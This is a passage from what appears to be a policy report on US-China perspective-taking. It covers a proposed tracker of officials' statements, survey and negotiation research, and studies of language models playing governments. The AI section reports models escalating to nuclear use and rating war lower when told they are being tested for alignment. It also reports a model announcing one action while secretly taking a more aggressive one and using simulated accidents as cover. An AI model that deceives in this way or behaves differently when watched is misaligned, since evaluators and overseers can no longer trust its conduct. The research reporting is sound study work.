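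Coders' standards can drift over the years, so each batch should include some unmarked passages that they scored in earlier periods. If the coders now score those passages 0.2 lower than before, most of a 0.3 fall in the scores of new passages is drift.

The researcher should write down what counts as a change before seeing any scores. A reasonable rule would require a difference of at least 0.3 from the speaker's or government's own baseline, with a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero after accounting for correlation between paragraphs from the same speech. The difference should also appear in more than one type of text. A summit or new chip controls might justify an extra comparison, but the researcher has to choose the dates before looking at the scores, because some pair of months will always seem to show a dramatic shift.

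Tracking more people produces more false alarms. Checking ten officials every quarter means 40 comparisons a year, so at the 5 percent significance level the tracker would report about two changes a year even if nothing had changed. Tightening the level to 0.5 percent would reduce this to one false alarm every five years, but would require 240 independent hand-scored paragraphs per period instead of 142.

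When a change passes the test, someone should read the passages behind it and check the second code. A fall in complexity deserves more attention when recognition of the rival's aims also falls than when the cause is simpler talk about American jobs. Even then, war would remain unlikely, because most crises end without war.

### Who could run it, and how speakers could game it

A university would be the most natural host. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, already brings together specialists on Chinese technology policy, and its *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collects their assessments of the May summit. DigiChina would still need coders trained to score complexity and a Chinese partner to help judge claims about Chinese aims. CISS has the right expertise, but its staff write some of the texts that the tracker would score, as do Brookings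 staff. A university in Canada or Singapore might find it easier to recruit coders from both countries and persuade readers that it favored neither.

An intelligence agency could also run a tracker and keep the results secret. Officials would then have less reason to adjust their language, but outsiders couldn't check the scores, and an agency that already distrusted the rival might interpret its statements to fit that expectation.

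Publishing the scores would give speakers a reason to manipulate them. A speechwriter could raise an AutoIC score by adding a few connecting phrases, or have one language model rewrite a speech until another scored it a 5. Beijing might find this easier than Washington, since one approved phrase can spread through many ministries' statements. Some speakers might prefer low scores. An American candidate could cite one as proof of toughness on China, and a government that wanted to look ready to fight could simplify its language on purpose.

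The tracker's operators could make the scores harder to game by relying on human coders, giving extra weight to unscripted answers, and waiting six months to publish results. They could also publish the scoring rules but keep the choice of passages secret until after each report. None of this would stop a government determined to manage its scores, and the delay would make the tracker useless as a warning.

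The second code is harder to game without consequences. To score 2 on both questions, an American official would have to describe China's aims in words that Chinese officials accept and say publicly that American chip controls give them reason to worry. Opponents at home would probably attack the official for it. Even if the official said it only for the score, Beijing could quote the acknowledgment in the next round of talks.

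## Whether officials can be helped to see the other side

The easiest way to encourage perspective-taking is to ask people to try it before they decide. Researchers have tested this on members of the public in the United States and China. It changed what some of them wanted their governments to do, but not always toward more peaceful policies.

### Prompting Americans and Chinese

In 2016 the political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, and they published the results in 2024. Respondents considered a conflict set either in the South China Sea or in Hawaii. In both countries, people attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones, as the security dilemma would predict. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese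 intentions.

The researchers asked some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions first. According to Abbe, Americans who did so became more willing to answer a de-escalatory step with one of their own, while Chinese respondents became more willing to escalate after the United States had de-escalated. Abbe does not report the size of these shifts.

Abbe gives two explanations for the Chinese result that are hard to reconcile. The first is that Chinese respondents saw de-escalation as weakness, and the second is that perspective-taking strengthened their existing tendency to see American actions as signs of resolve. Reassurance would help only in the second case, because someone who escalates when a rival looks determined may be afraid, while someone who escalates when a rival looks weak is seizing an opportunity.

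Perspective-taking can backfire even when people reason sensibly. Suppose the United States pulls two warships back, and a Chinese observer thinks it equally likely that Washington is frightened or ambitious. If the observer imagines that a frightened government would pull back 60 percent of the time and an ambitious one 20 percent, then by Bayes' rule the observer's estimate that Washington is frightened rises from 50 to 75 percent. A second observer imagines that ambitious governments often pull back to buy time and frightened ones rarely dare to, and so reverses the two percentages. This observer's estimate falls from 50 to 25 percent. Both have thought about the American position, but they disagree about how each kind of government behaves, and more perspective-taking won't resolve that disagreement.

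Landau-Wells, whose own experiment found that effort didn't guarantee accuracy, similarly argues that people may respond sensibly to an imagined rival who may differ from the real one.

By contrast, *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of existing survey and experimental data from both countries, reports that perspective-taking reduced the preference for escalation. An average over two countries can hide opposite effects, so this result doesn't count against the 2016 finding without a separate figure for Chinese respondents.

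In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) tested whether reminders could make the American and Chinese publics less afraid of each other. In surveys in early 2020 and mid-2023, they prompted respondents to think about one of four things that scholars expect to ease the security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive forces, the two countries' economic dependence on each other, their nuclear weapons, or the fact that the dilemma affects both sides. The last prompt is the closest to perspective-taking. None of the four easily reduced the sense of threat. A survey prompt is a fair test of what one sentence in a briefing paper can achieve, though months of study might do more.

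How Americans respond to perspective-taking also depends on party. Casler and Groves (2021), in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, asked 4,788 Americans whether the United States should accept treaty requirements either to cut carbon emissions or to stop developing and producing tactical nuclear weapons. Some respondents first had to take the perspective of the leader of China or India. This raised support only slightly overall, but much more among independents and moderate Republicans, who hold their views less firmly than strong partisans and start out less favorable to such treaties than Democrats.

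*Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, a post on the JOP blog, describes further tests suggesting that the prompt worked mainly by making respondents feel more warmly toward the other country, and that strategic calculation played little part. The prompt therefore produced some cooperation, but through something closer to empathic concern than to a better understanding of Chinese or Indian aims.

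### From the public to officials

In 2022, Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists have tended to exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Officials know more than survey respondents, but many of the differences in attitudes came from who joins the elite rather than from expertise. It is therefore reasonable to expect officials to react to a perspective-taking prompt roughly as the public did, though the comparison didn't test that prompt in particular.

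Expertise doesn't reliably prevent misreading either. Kertzer and four colleagues compared surveys from 2004 to 2024 of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was, mostly because they relied on a stereotype. Judging the Chinese leadership should be harder than judging their own compatriots, whose views are easy to find in polls.

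There are also reasons to expect prompts to work less well on officials. Political appointees are often strong partisans, the group that Casler and Groves found hardest to move. Abbe cites experiments showing that people with power are worse at seeing the perspectives of those with less. The 2016 results may also be out of date for Americans. The share who called China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024. Opinion has since softened, but 71 percent still viewed China unfavorably in 2026. Abbe thinks Americans may now react more like the Chinese respondents did.

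Officials also have careers to protect. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) conducted more than 50 interviews and surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals about China. They found a noticeable variety of opinions, but many participants spoke of "groupthink" or "hawkflation", and about a quarter of the survey respondents described professional pressure. An official could understand Beijing much better after a training course but keep giving the same speeches, and a tracker of public statements would miss the improvement.

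### When perspective-taking helps negotiators

Perspective-taking often helps in negotiations. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) compared it with empathy, meaning emotional connection with the other person, in three studies. Perspective-takers were better at finding hidden agreements, and they created more value and claimed more of it. Empathy helped less and sometimes made a deal harder to find.

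A hidden agreement exists when the two sides' stated positions conflict but their underlying interests don't. In the planned channel for AI incidents, for example, Washington might demand an alert within an hour of any serious incident, and Beijing might refuse because sending one would look like admitting fault. An American negotiator who understood this could offer alerts that admit no fault. One who only sympathized with Beijing's discomfort might instead give up the one-hour deadline, even though Beijing had no objection to it.

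Abbe describes a 2013 study by Gilin and colleagues that used a setting closer to military rivalry. Canadian participants played several rounds of a simulated arms race against an "enemy", each trying to maximize their own gains. In face-to-face negotiations, individuals who did more perspective-taking won more for themselves. When both members of a pair did it, they earned more together and had more peaceful outcomes. More empathic individuals did worse against their opponents, and pairs with more empathy had fewer peaceful outcomes. These are correlations, so some other quality of good perspective-takers, such as patience, may explain part of the benefit.

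Perspective-taking can make agreement harder when people are competing. Pierce and colleagues (2013) call it a "relational amplifier". It helps people who are cooperating notice shared interests, but it draws competitors' attention to what their opponent might do to them, and they begin to protect themselves. In their study, competitive perspective-takers became more willing to lie to their counterpart and to behave deceptively in unrelated matters. In an experiment in China's Zhejiang province, students who took their partner's perspective sent the partner more money when the setting was cooperative but less when it was competitive, because in a competitive setting they assumed the partner had little goodwill toward them.

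A 2018 meta-analysis by Longmire and Harrison fits this account. In situations that mixed cooperation with competition, perspective-taking benefited the person who did it, but it benefited both sides only when they saw the task as collaborative. Most participants were North American or European students and working adults. But a study that paired Chinese and Korean negotiators with Americans and Canadians also found that those who considered their counterpart's culture gained more for themselves without increasing the total value of the deal.

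This suggests that in the AI talks, how the two governments define the task may matter as much as how hard their delegates try to see the other side. Delegates who meet to compare ways of testing a dangerous model share a problem. If they also bargain over chip controls, understanding the other side better may mainly help each side press its advantage. No experiment has tested this with American and Chinese negotiators on AI, and the two governments may not be willing to separate the subjects.

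It also matters whether people take the other side's perspective by habit or because they are told to. Casler and Groves found a substantial correlation between how empathetic people said they were and their support for treaties, but the prompt had little effect overall. *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* reports a similar difference in its title. If habitual perspective-takers succeed because of years of practice, or because of something else about them, a government would gain more by choosing them as negotiators than by reminding others to imagine the other side.

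### Abbe's case for seeking information

Abbe's argument begins with how people imagine another mind. They start from their own view and adjust it, usually too little. In one experiment, participants moved objects in a grid as instructed by a partner who couldn't see some of the objects. Of the American students, 65 percent moved a wrong object or had to ask what the partner meant at least once, while only one Chinese student did. A similar study of British and Taiwanese adults found the same biases in both groups, so the national difference is uncertain, though the tendency to start from one's own view is better established.

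People rely more on stereotypes when the other person seems foreign. In another study, American and British students overestimated how far Chinese students endorsed collectivist values, which were about equally common in both groups. Competition then discourages people from checking their assumptions. When American negotiators assume that the other side's interests are opposed to theirs, they judge those interests less accurately, ask fewer questions about them, and overestimate how well they understand them.

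Abbe concludes that imagining the other side's view has to go together with perspective seeking. An American analyst who believes Beijing wants the AI dialogue only to slow American companies should write down what would count against that belief, such as an offer from Beijing to share its own test results, and then look for it.

Imagining the other side's views sometimes works. Americans estimated Chinese values more accurately after researchers prompted them to think about how they resembled a Chinese student. This is one of the few exercises that improved accuracy about the other country. It worked because the Americans projected their own values onto Chinese people, and the two groups were similar. The same exercise might make an American less accurate about chip controls, where the governments' positions differ.

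A greater difficulty is that people can refuse to believe good information. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the US government explained that its maps were out of date and offered evidence, but Chinese leaders and the public found an accident implausible. Abbe treats this as a warning against settling on a hostile explanation. It is also a warning about perspective seeking, because a government that distrusts its rival will distrust what the rival tells it. Governments should be more willing to believe information from a source with no stake in the answer.

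Surveys can sometimes tell officials things about the other side that they would be unlikely to work out by introspection. In a 2015 survey experiment by Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston, summarized on HKU's *Faculty members* page on Quek, the Chinese public disapproved more of leaders who backed down in a crisis under an American military threat than of leaders who conceded without giving any reason. Such a threat may therefore not give Chinese leaders the excuse to back down that an American planner might expect. Approval rose when leaders cited the cost of conflict to China's development or accepted United Nations mediation.

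### The four ways of seeing

The US Army once taught a simple exercise for organizing such guesses. Until 2020, its red-teaming course at Fort Leavenworth used a grid called the "four ways of seeing", which asks how each side sees itself and how it sees the other. Here is the grid for the agreement on AI supply chains that the United States signed with nine other countries in 2026:

| | The United States | China |
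|---|---|---|
| Seen from Washington | A buyer protecting itself and its partners from a cut-off | A supplier that uses minerals as a weapon |
| Seen from Beijing | A rival drawing ideological lines and forming a closed circle | A country that treats AI as the common wealth of humanity and restricts exports only when provoked |

The diagonals show mirror imaging, in which each government sees itself as reasonable and the other as aggressive. Reading down a column is more useful because it shows two explanations of the same conduct. For example, China's absence from the agreement fits both the American account, that the members are reducing their dependence on one supplier, and the Chinese account, that they are shutting China out.

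An analyst should then mark which cells rest on evidence. The Chinese view of the United States comes from foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning's remarks on the agreement. The claim that China restricts exports only when provoked is an inference from the timing of its rare-earth controls, and the American row is a guess at what an official might say. The analyst can replace the guesses with officials' actual statements, then look for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. If members may still buy from China and the terms allow new countries to join, publishing the terms would support the American account. If the terms require members to avoid Chinese suppliers, Beijing has understood the agreement fairly well, and the Americans may need to correct their view of themselves.

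The grid makes people attempt all four views, so it raises effort at least minimally. It might also raise the complexity of what they write, since they have at least two views in front of them. But nothing in the exercise stops a confident analyst from filling every cell with stereotypes. Abbe reports that when military culture programs evaluated themselves at all, they tended to count attendance rather than measure whether participants became more flexible or better at their jobs. Attendance counts don't show whether the exercise raised accuracy.

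### Red teams

A red team is a group that argues from the adversary's position or attacks its own side's plan. Its members might play Chinese officials who receive an American AI incident alert at midnight and have to decide what it means. The assignment requires someone to take the adversary's perspective, and it allows a junior official to say that an American policy looks threatening. This is useful because a quarter of people in the profession describe pressure over their views.

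A red team won't necessarily understand the rival it plays. In three large experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, groups were as susceptible as individuals to biases that tend to make people more hawkish. Diverse groups did about as badly as homogeneous ones. A red team of Americans who have never worked in China may agree on a vivid but mistaken picture of Beijing, and a language model playing the rival may produce one too.

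The timing of a red team's report may matter more than who is on the team. In another group experiment, by Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when given new information. A red team is therefore likely to have little influence if it reports after the main group has formed an opinion. It should report first, or members of the main group should write down their own estimates before they meet.

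Abbe adds that leaders should rotate the dissenting role, because colleagues learn to discount a person or office that always holds it, and should not treat the team's report as a list of objections to refute. The team could also give probabilities for Beijing's next response, while a second group of analysts does the same without role-playing. After a few dozen questions, comparing the two groups' Brier scores will show whether the role-play improves accuracy.

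### Asking the other side directly

The best evidence on accuracy favors asking people for their point of view over trying to imagine it. Abbe draws on a 2018 paper by Tal Eyal and colleagues, subtitled "Accurately Understanding the Mind of Another Requires Getting Perspective, Not Taking Perspective". In 25 experiments, telling people to imagine someone else's point of view did not consistently make them more accurate. In the last experiment, talking with the other person did make them more accurate.

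The other person in such an experiment has little reason to lie. Governments often have reason to, so diplomats should begin with questions that both sides want answered correctly. China might mislead the United States about how capable its models are, but it gains nothing if American officials misread its incident alerts. Each side could ask what the other would assume if it received a given message at a given hour, and whether it would interpret six hours of silence as confusion or concealment.

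Mediators also state the other party's view aloud, according to *I understand you feel that way, but I feel this way*, a study of language in conflict. An American delegate could say, "We understand that you object to naming the company because it would look like an admission of guilt," and wait for a correction. This shows the other side that the delegate is trying to take its perspective, and it prompts the rival to say directly whether the description is accurate, which official texts rarely record.

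Governments can also volunteer their view. In 2020 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to dispel fears in Beijing that the United States was about to attack. Abbe thinks the call may have helped avert a crisis. For the call to work, Milley had to know about the fear and Li had to believe him. An ambiguous message may do harm, since Abbe concludes from the research on competition that each side will almost certainly read it as a threat.

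### Unofficial expert dialogues

When officials can't speak freely, scholars and retired officials sometimes meet in their place. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman held private workshops in which influential Israelis and Palestinians explained their needs and fears to each other before looking for solutions. Abbe cites his work as a model for handling conflicts of interest. Brookings and CISS, a center at Tsinghua, have brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss AI since 2019.

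Such meetings make asking easier, because a participant can describe a government's worry without committing the government to anything. They also frame the task as a joint one, the condition under which perspective-taking benefited both sides in the meta-analysis. Both are reasons to expect participants to understand the other side more accurately and cooperate more. These gains are hard to measure because participants choose to attend, and those who understand the other country better than their colleagues do may have done so before the first meeting.

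The organizers could measure the change fairly cheaply with matched surveys of fears about AI before and after each meeting. Specialists who applied but couldn't attend would serve as the comparison group.

Any improvement then has to reach people in government, and a participant who comes home saying that Chinese fears are reasonable may lose influence. Including an official's trusted adviser might help more than inviting another academic. Kertzer and colleagues examined 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They found that confrontational choices were more likely the more hawks dominated the debate, even after accounting for the president's own inclinations. If hawkish advisers can influence a president's choices, well-informed ones may too.

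### Training people to score higher

Courses can raise integrative complexity. In a 2013 study, the psychologists Jose Liht and Sara Savage tested a course that exposed young British Muslims to conflicting Muslim views on contested subjects and had them look for the values behind each view. The 81 participants scored higher on integrative complexity by the end. However, the course aimed to reduce the appeal of extremism, which is a different goal from preparing an official to negotiate with Beijing.

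Higher scores after training don't show that people understand their opponents better. An official who knows a lot about China may write with more complexity because they have more ideas to connect, but coaching changes the writing without adding to that knowledge. Similarly, students who have read widely tend to cite more books, but a teacher who demands more citations may get longer bibliographies from students who have read no more than before.

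It can even remove something true. Suppose that Chinese officials have said privately that they would treat any incident alert as an admission of guilt, and an American official writes:

> Beijing will treat every alert as a confession. We should not send any until both sides agree in writing that sending one is not an admission of fault.

This gets a 1, or perhaps a 2 for the condition, though it correctly identifies Beijing's worry and suggests a remedy. After a course in complexity, the official writes:

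> We want alerts because they save time, and Beijing wants them because they reveal our weaknesses. Both aims are understandable, but they conflict, because a more detailed alert lets the other side act faster but also reveals more about the sender.

The new version would probably score 5, but it replaces an accurate account of Beijing's fears with invented claims about what Beijing wants. It also drops the written agreement that might have solved the problem.

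Complexity training could still be useful as preparation, because someone who has practiced holding two views in mind may ask better questions and dismiss fewer of the answers. A foreign ministry could test this by randomly assigning its China staff to complexity training, several weeks of interviews with Chinese specialists, both, or neither. Everyone would then write about a dispute, guess how a separate panel of Chinese specialists rates its own fears, and forecast Beijing's next public statements. If the training raises the complexity scores of the staff's writing without improving their guesses or forecasts, it has changed only how they write. If it helps only those who also did the interviews, officials should take the training before they start asking questions.

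## How well AI models represent a rival's thinking

An American official who has no China specialist to ask and no time to organize a red team can use a language model as an adviser. The official can ask it to describe the rival's view ("Why does Beijing object to the chip controls?"), play the rival ("You are a Chinese vice minister, and Washington has just tightened the controls"), or forecast the rival's next move ("Will Beijing limit mineral exports by March?"). A model may do one of these well and another badly, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

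Most published tests have models recommend what a government *should* do. A model's advice to China isn't a forecast of what China will do, since governments often do things an adviser would call unwise. The advice does show what the model associates with China, so these tests are still somewhat relevant to perspective-taking.

Few studies directly test how well AI models represent a rival's thinking. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened nearly 80,000 records, mostly the titles and abstracts of papers from 2018 to April 2026, and found only 12 that evaluated AI on foreign policy work or a close stand-in for it. One difficulty they name is that there are no agreed right answers, since governments hide or misstate some of what they want.

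### Describing the rival's view in two languages

A model's account of a dispute might favor the country that built the model. It might also just agree with whatever the question suggests. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, separated these two tendencies by asking each question twice, the second time in reverse. They tested five Chinese models, five American ones and one European one on seven topics in US-China relations, in English and in Mandarin. (The study first appeared in 2025, but its current version covers newer models.)

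One of the questions was whether a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability or to undermine it. A model that agrees it would do more to preserve stability scores +1, toward the American side. If the model also agrees with the reversed statement, it scores −1, and the average of 0 shows that it was only being agreeable. If it rejects the reversed statement, it scores +1 both times. The full scale runs from −2, most favorable to China, to +2, most favorable to the United States.

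On a scale where positive scores favor the United States, the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American models +0.12. The gap was widest on Taiwan, at 1.5 points. On technology and semiconductors, the American models favored the United States (+0.87), but the Chinese models were almost exactly neutral (+0.03), so they didn't simply repeat Beijing's position on chips.

Language affected the scores about as much as the models' origin did. All 11 models were more favorable to China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. Guey and colleagues also tested Portuguese as a check, and it moved the scores by only 0.12 points, so most of the shift is specific to Mandarin.

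An analyst who asks an American model in English may therefore get a noticeably different account than a colleague who asks a Chinese model in Mandarin. The scores don't show which account is more accurate. A model could side with the United States and still describe Chinese fears as Chinese officials would. Asking in Mandarin may bring the answer closer to what Chinese officials think, or only to what they publish. *Echoes of Power* (2025) has the same limitation. It compared ChatGPT with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, on 50 questions and found that each reflected its home country's perspective. This finding shows bias, but not how well either model represents the other country's thinking.

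### Playing a government

The early experiments used invented countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time control eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and wrote private reasons for each choice. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three opening scenarios.

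The countries' military strength rose with every model and in every scenario, although they could have disarmed. Rivera and colleagues concluded from the models' written reasons that the models tended to equate arms with security. In one run, GPT-3.5 played a country called Red, whose neighbor Purple acquired nuclear weapons. The model called this "a significant threat" and launched a full nuclear attack. In the reasoning the researchers quote, it didn't consider whether Purple wanted the weapons for defense. The researchers suggest that the models may behave this way because scholars, whose work they learned from, write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down.

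*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used real countries and compared the models with people. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played a game in which they advised the American president during a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. Three OpenAI models simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on 10 actions, and the newer GPT-4o on 9.

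Both the experts and the models responded differently when China tried to escalate than when it tried to preserve the status quo. But China's moves came from a script, so the game didn't test whether either group could work out what China wanted.

A smaller experiment in the study is more relevant to playing a rival. Lamparth and colleagues told the models that all members of a team were "strict pacifists" or, in other runs, "aggressive sociopaths", but this made no significant difference to what the teams did. The simulated members also rarely disagreed, even when they were instructed to reach an agreement through discussion. A model that fails to distinguish such extreme characters is unlikely to capture the differences between a Chinese vice minister and an American one. These models are old, and current ones may well be better at staying in a role, but someone would have to repeat the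 experiment to find out.

How aggressive a simulated government looks also depends on the exercise. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models could negotiate, match the other side's move or escalate, and they escalated in only one of more than 700 decisions in English. Different models can play the same government very differently. In the first round of a simulation in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) involving the United States, China and Taiwan, the human participant playing the United States chose sanctions on members of the Chinese Communist Party, while the models' choices ranged from the same sanctions to halving exports of semiconductor technology to China.

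### What changes when the country is China

Two benchmarks from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI use the same scenarios with different country names. In the first, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for recommendations in 400 scenarios, such as a dispute over a border treaty. The models generally recommended less force to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Three of them, including the Chinese model Qwen2, advised the United States and Britain to use force in more than half of the two-option scenarios. No model advised China, Russia or India to use force that often.

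The models also advised China and Russia to refuse cooperation more often than they advised the United States and Britain to. Together, the results suggest that the models stereotype China as cautious and uncooperative. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show whether this stereotype is accurate.

The second benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested four American and four Chinese models. In 76 of its scenarios, a nuclear-armed state in a crisis has to decide how far to escalate. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in about 10 percent of responses when advising the United States, the lowest rate for any country, and in 31 percent when advising North Korea, the highest. China's rate was just below Britain's. In the first benchmark, the United States was among the countries that models most often advised to use force.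 The two results can both be right, because the benchmarks tested different models on different decisions, but they give no reason to think that models consistently treat the same countries as more warlike.

In a follow-up check, a quarter of the responses that advised China mentioned its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. These responses showed knowledge specific to China, which is encouraging, though the check used only 17 prompts for all countries combined. How much the pledge affected the models' choices is less clear, because they chose nuclear options only slightly more often for Britain, which has made no such pledge, than for China.

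A model's country of origin did not reliably predict its behavior. GLM and ERNIE are both Chinese, but GLM chose nuclear options most often, in 23 percent of responses, and ERNIE least often, in 8 percent. Individual models were often inconsistent too. Jensen and colleagues gave each model each prompt five times, and all five answers matched on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asks a model to play the role of the Chinese government should therefore run the exercise many times and look at the range of answers, because a single run may be unusual.

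### One added sentence, or another language

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 20 models, including several from 2026 such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. Each model played the leader of an unnamed country and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. In half the runs, the prompt began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

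That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings for 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12.

The experiment didn't test how well models understand a rival, since the prompt contained nothing about how the other government saw the dispute. But it suggests a risk in using a model to play a rival leader. If something in the prompt makes the exercise look like a test of alignment with human values, a model playing Xi Jinping may make him more peaceful and more concerned about civilians than he really is. The model may also portray him differently when an agency tests it than when analysts use it.

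The language of the exercise can also affect a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. In a version where the country was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

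Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 percent of runs to 93 percent. When told to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37 percent. Two Chinese models, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every language and version of the game.

Touchent didn't test Chinese, so the study doesn't show whether a simulated Chinese official would act differently when the model reasons in Chinese. The Japanese result makes this worth checking. But a change in behavior doesn't prove insight into a culture, since reasoning in Japanese produced restraint even in a game about two fictional countries.

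### Forecasting an opponent's moves

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how well models predict a rival. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next action, announced an intention, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

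The actions formed a ladder. Returning to the starting position was worth 0 points, major conventional operations 80, the first use of tactical nuclear weapons 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but Payne used the points to measure how far each prediction was from what the opponent did:

| Model | Average error | Overall tendency | Average error when it expected too little aggression |
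|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 points too high | 172 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 points too low | 135 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 points too high | 179 points |

Payne considers the models generally accurate. An error of 85 points is small near the top of the ladder, where hundreds of points separate a tactical strike from all-out war, but near the bottom it equals the gap between backing off and a major conventional attack. As with human forecasters, it also matters whether the predictions beat a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last action.

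GPT-5.2 usually acted with restraint when a game had no deadline, and it predicted too much restraint from others. This looks like mirror imaging, which Payne also finds in the model's written reasoning. For example, Claude often announced one action and took a more aggressive one, apparently on purpose, but GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude had tried and failed to do what it announced. The averages are weaker evidence of mirror imaging than this example because the models faced different opponents. GPT-5.2 mostly predicted the moves of two aggressive players, while Gemini often predicted those of GPT-5.2. A fairer comparison would have all three models predict the same player's moves.

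The worst errors came in games with a deadline. In one, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2, which was about to lose anyway, threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Claude's interpretation fit GPT-5.2's past behavior but missed how the approaching deadline had changed the consequences of restraint. An AI adviser could make the same mistake about Beijing. If it has learned from years of formal protests against chip controls, it may keep forecasting protests after Chinese leaders have concluded that protests don't work.

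The models could describe the security dilemma, but crediting the other side with defensive motives didn't reliably lead them to show restraint. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike, then de-escalated. In another, it described a dangerous spiral but still chose a large nuclear campaign, reasoning that rivals everywhere would notice if it backed down.

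No model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, in 21 games. An American negotiator who practiced with a simulated Beijing that never concedes could conclude that offers are pointless. The game also simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident. In several games, Claude reasoned that its own accident was useful cover for a deliberate nuclear signal. If a model like this played China in a rehearsal of the planned channel for AI incidents, it might exploit accidents instead of reporting them, regardless of what the real China would do.

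All of these predictions were about other language models, whereas forecasts about governments have to be tested against real events. A model trained in 2026 may seem to forecast China's reaction to the October 2022 chip controls when it has only read about what happened. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) calls this temporal leakage. The safest remedy is to ask only about events that haven't happened yet and score the answers later, for example with the Brier score. The same paper cites a 2024 benchmark in which models did much worse than expert forecasters on such questions, though that result is too old to be strong evidence about current models. It also cites a 2025 study in which models changed their forecasts too little when new evidence arrived, an error that resembles Claude's on turn 11.

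### Why Chinese leaders are hard to imitate

Language models can imitate some politicians well. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) reports that a model with access to individual members' Twitter posts could write new posts largely indistinguishable from the real ones. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026) simulates each member of the committee that sets American interest rates, combines the simulated members' views and checks the result against the committee's actual decisions.

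Both projects depend on public records of individual officials' views, which hardly exist for Chinese leaders. Members of Congress post constantly in their own voices, and the interest-rate committee publishes its members' votes. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, doesn't publish its debates, and its members rarely speak without a script. A model can probably write a convincing speech by Xi because it has many to learn from. But the speech would contain no information about what Xi says in private, and its authentic style might persuade a reader that it does.

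The official record is also repetitive, so the phrases that Chinese ministries favor appear many times in a language model's training text. Because models learn which words tend to follow which, a model asked what China wants from AI governance is likely to repeat the ministries' wording, whether or not it reflects the real aim. Much English writing about China is by foreigners, so an answer in English may instead describe how American analysts imagine Beijing. Guey and colleagues think differences in training text probably explain the shift they found in Mandarin, although they couldn't test this directly.

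Developers then train their models further to be helpful and avoid harm, which can change how a model plays a hostile character. Rivera and colleagues included a version of GPT-4 without this further training. In the scenario that began peacefully, about 7 percent of its actions were nuclear, while the finished GPT-4 took no nuclear actions. That version also followed instructions poorly, so safety training may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that has learned to avoid violent choices may also avoid them when playing a leader who has not, and an analyst could easily mistake this restraint for evidence about China.

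### Why a balanced answer scores well

Suppose an official asks two AI advisers how Beijing will respond to new chip controls. The first replies:

> Beijing wants to discourage further controls but also keep the AI dialogue going. Strong retaliation might deter Washington but could end the talks, so Beijing will probably limit itself to a protest.

The second replies:

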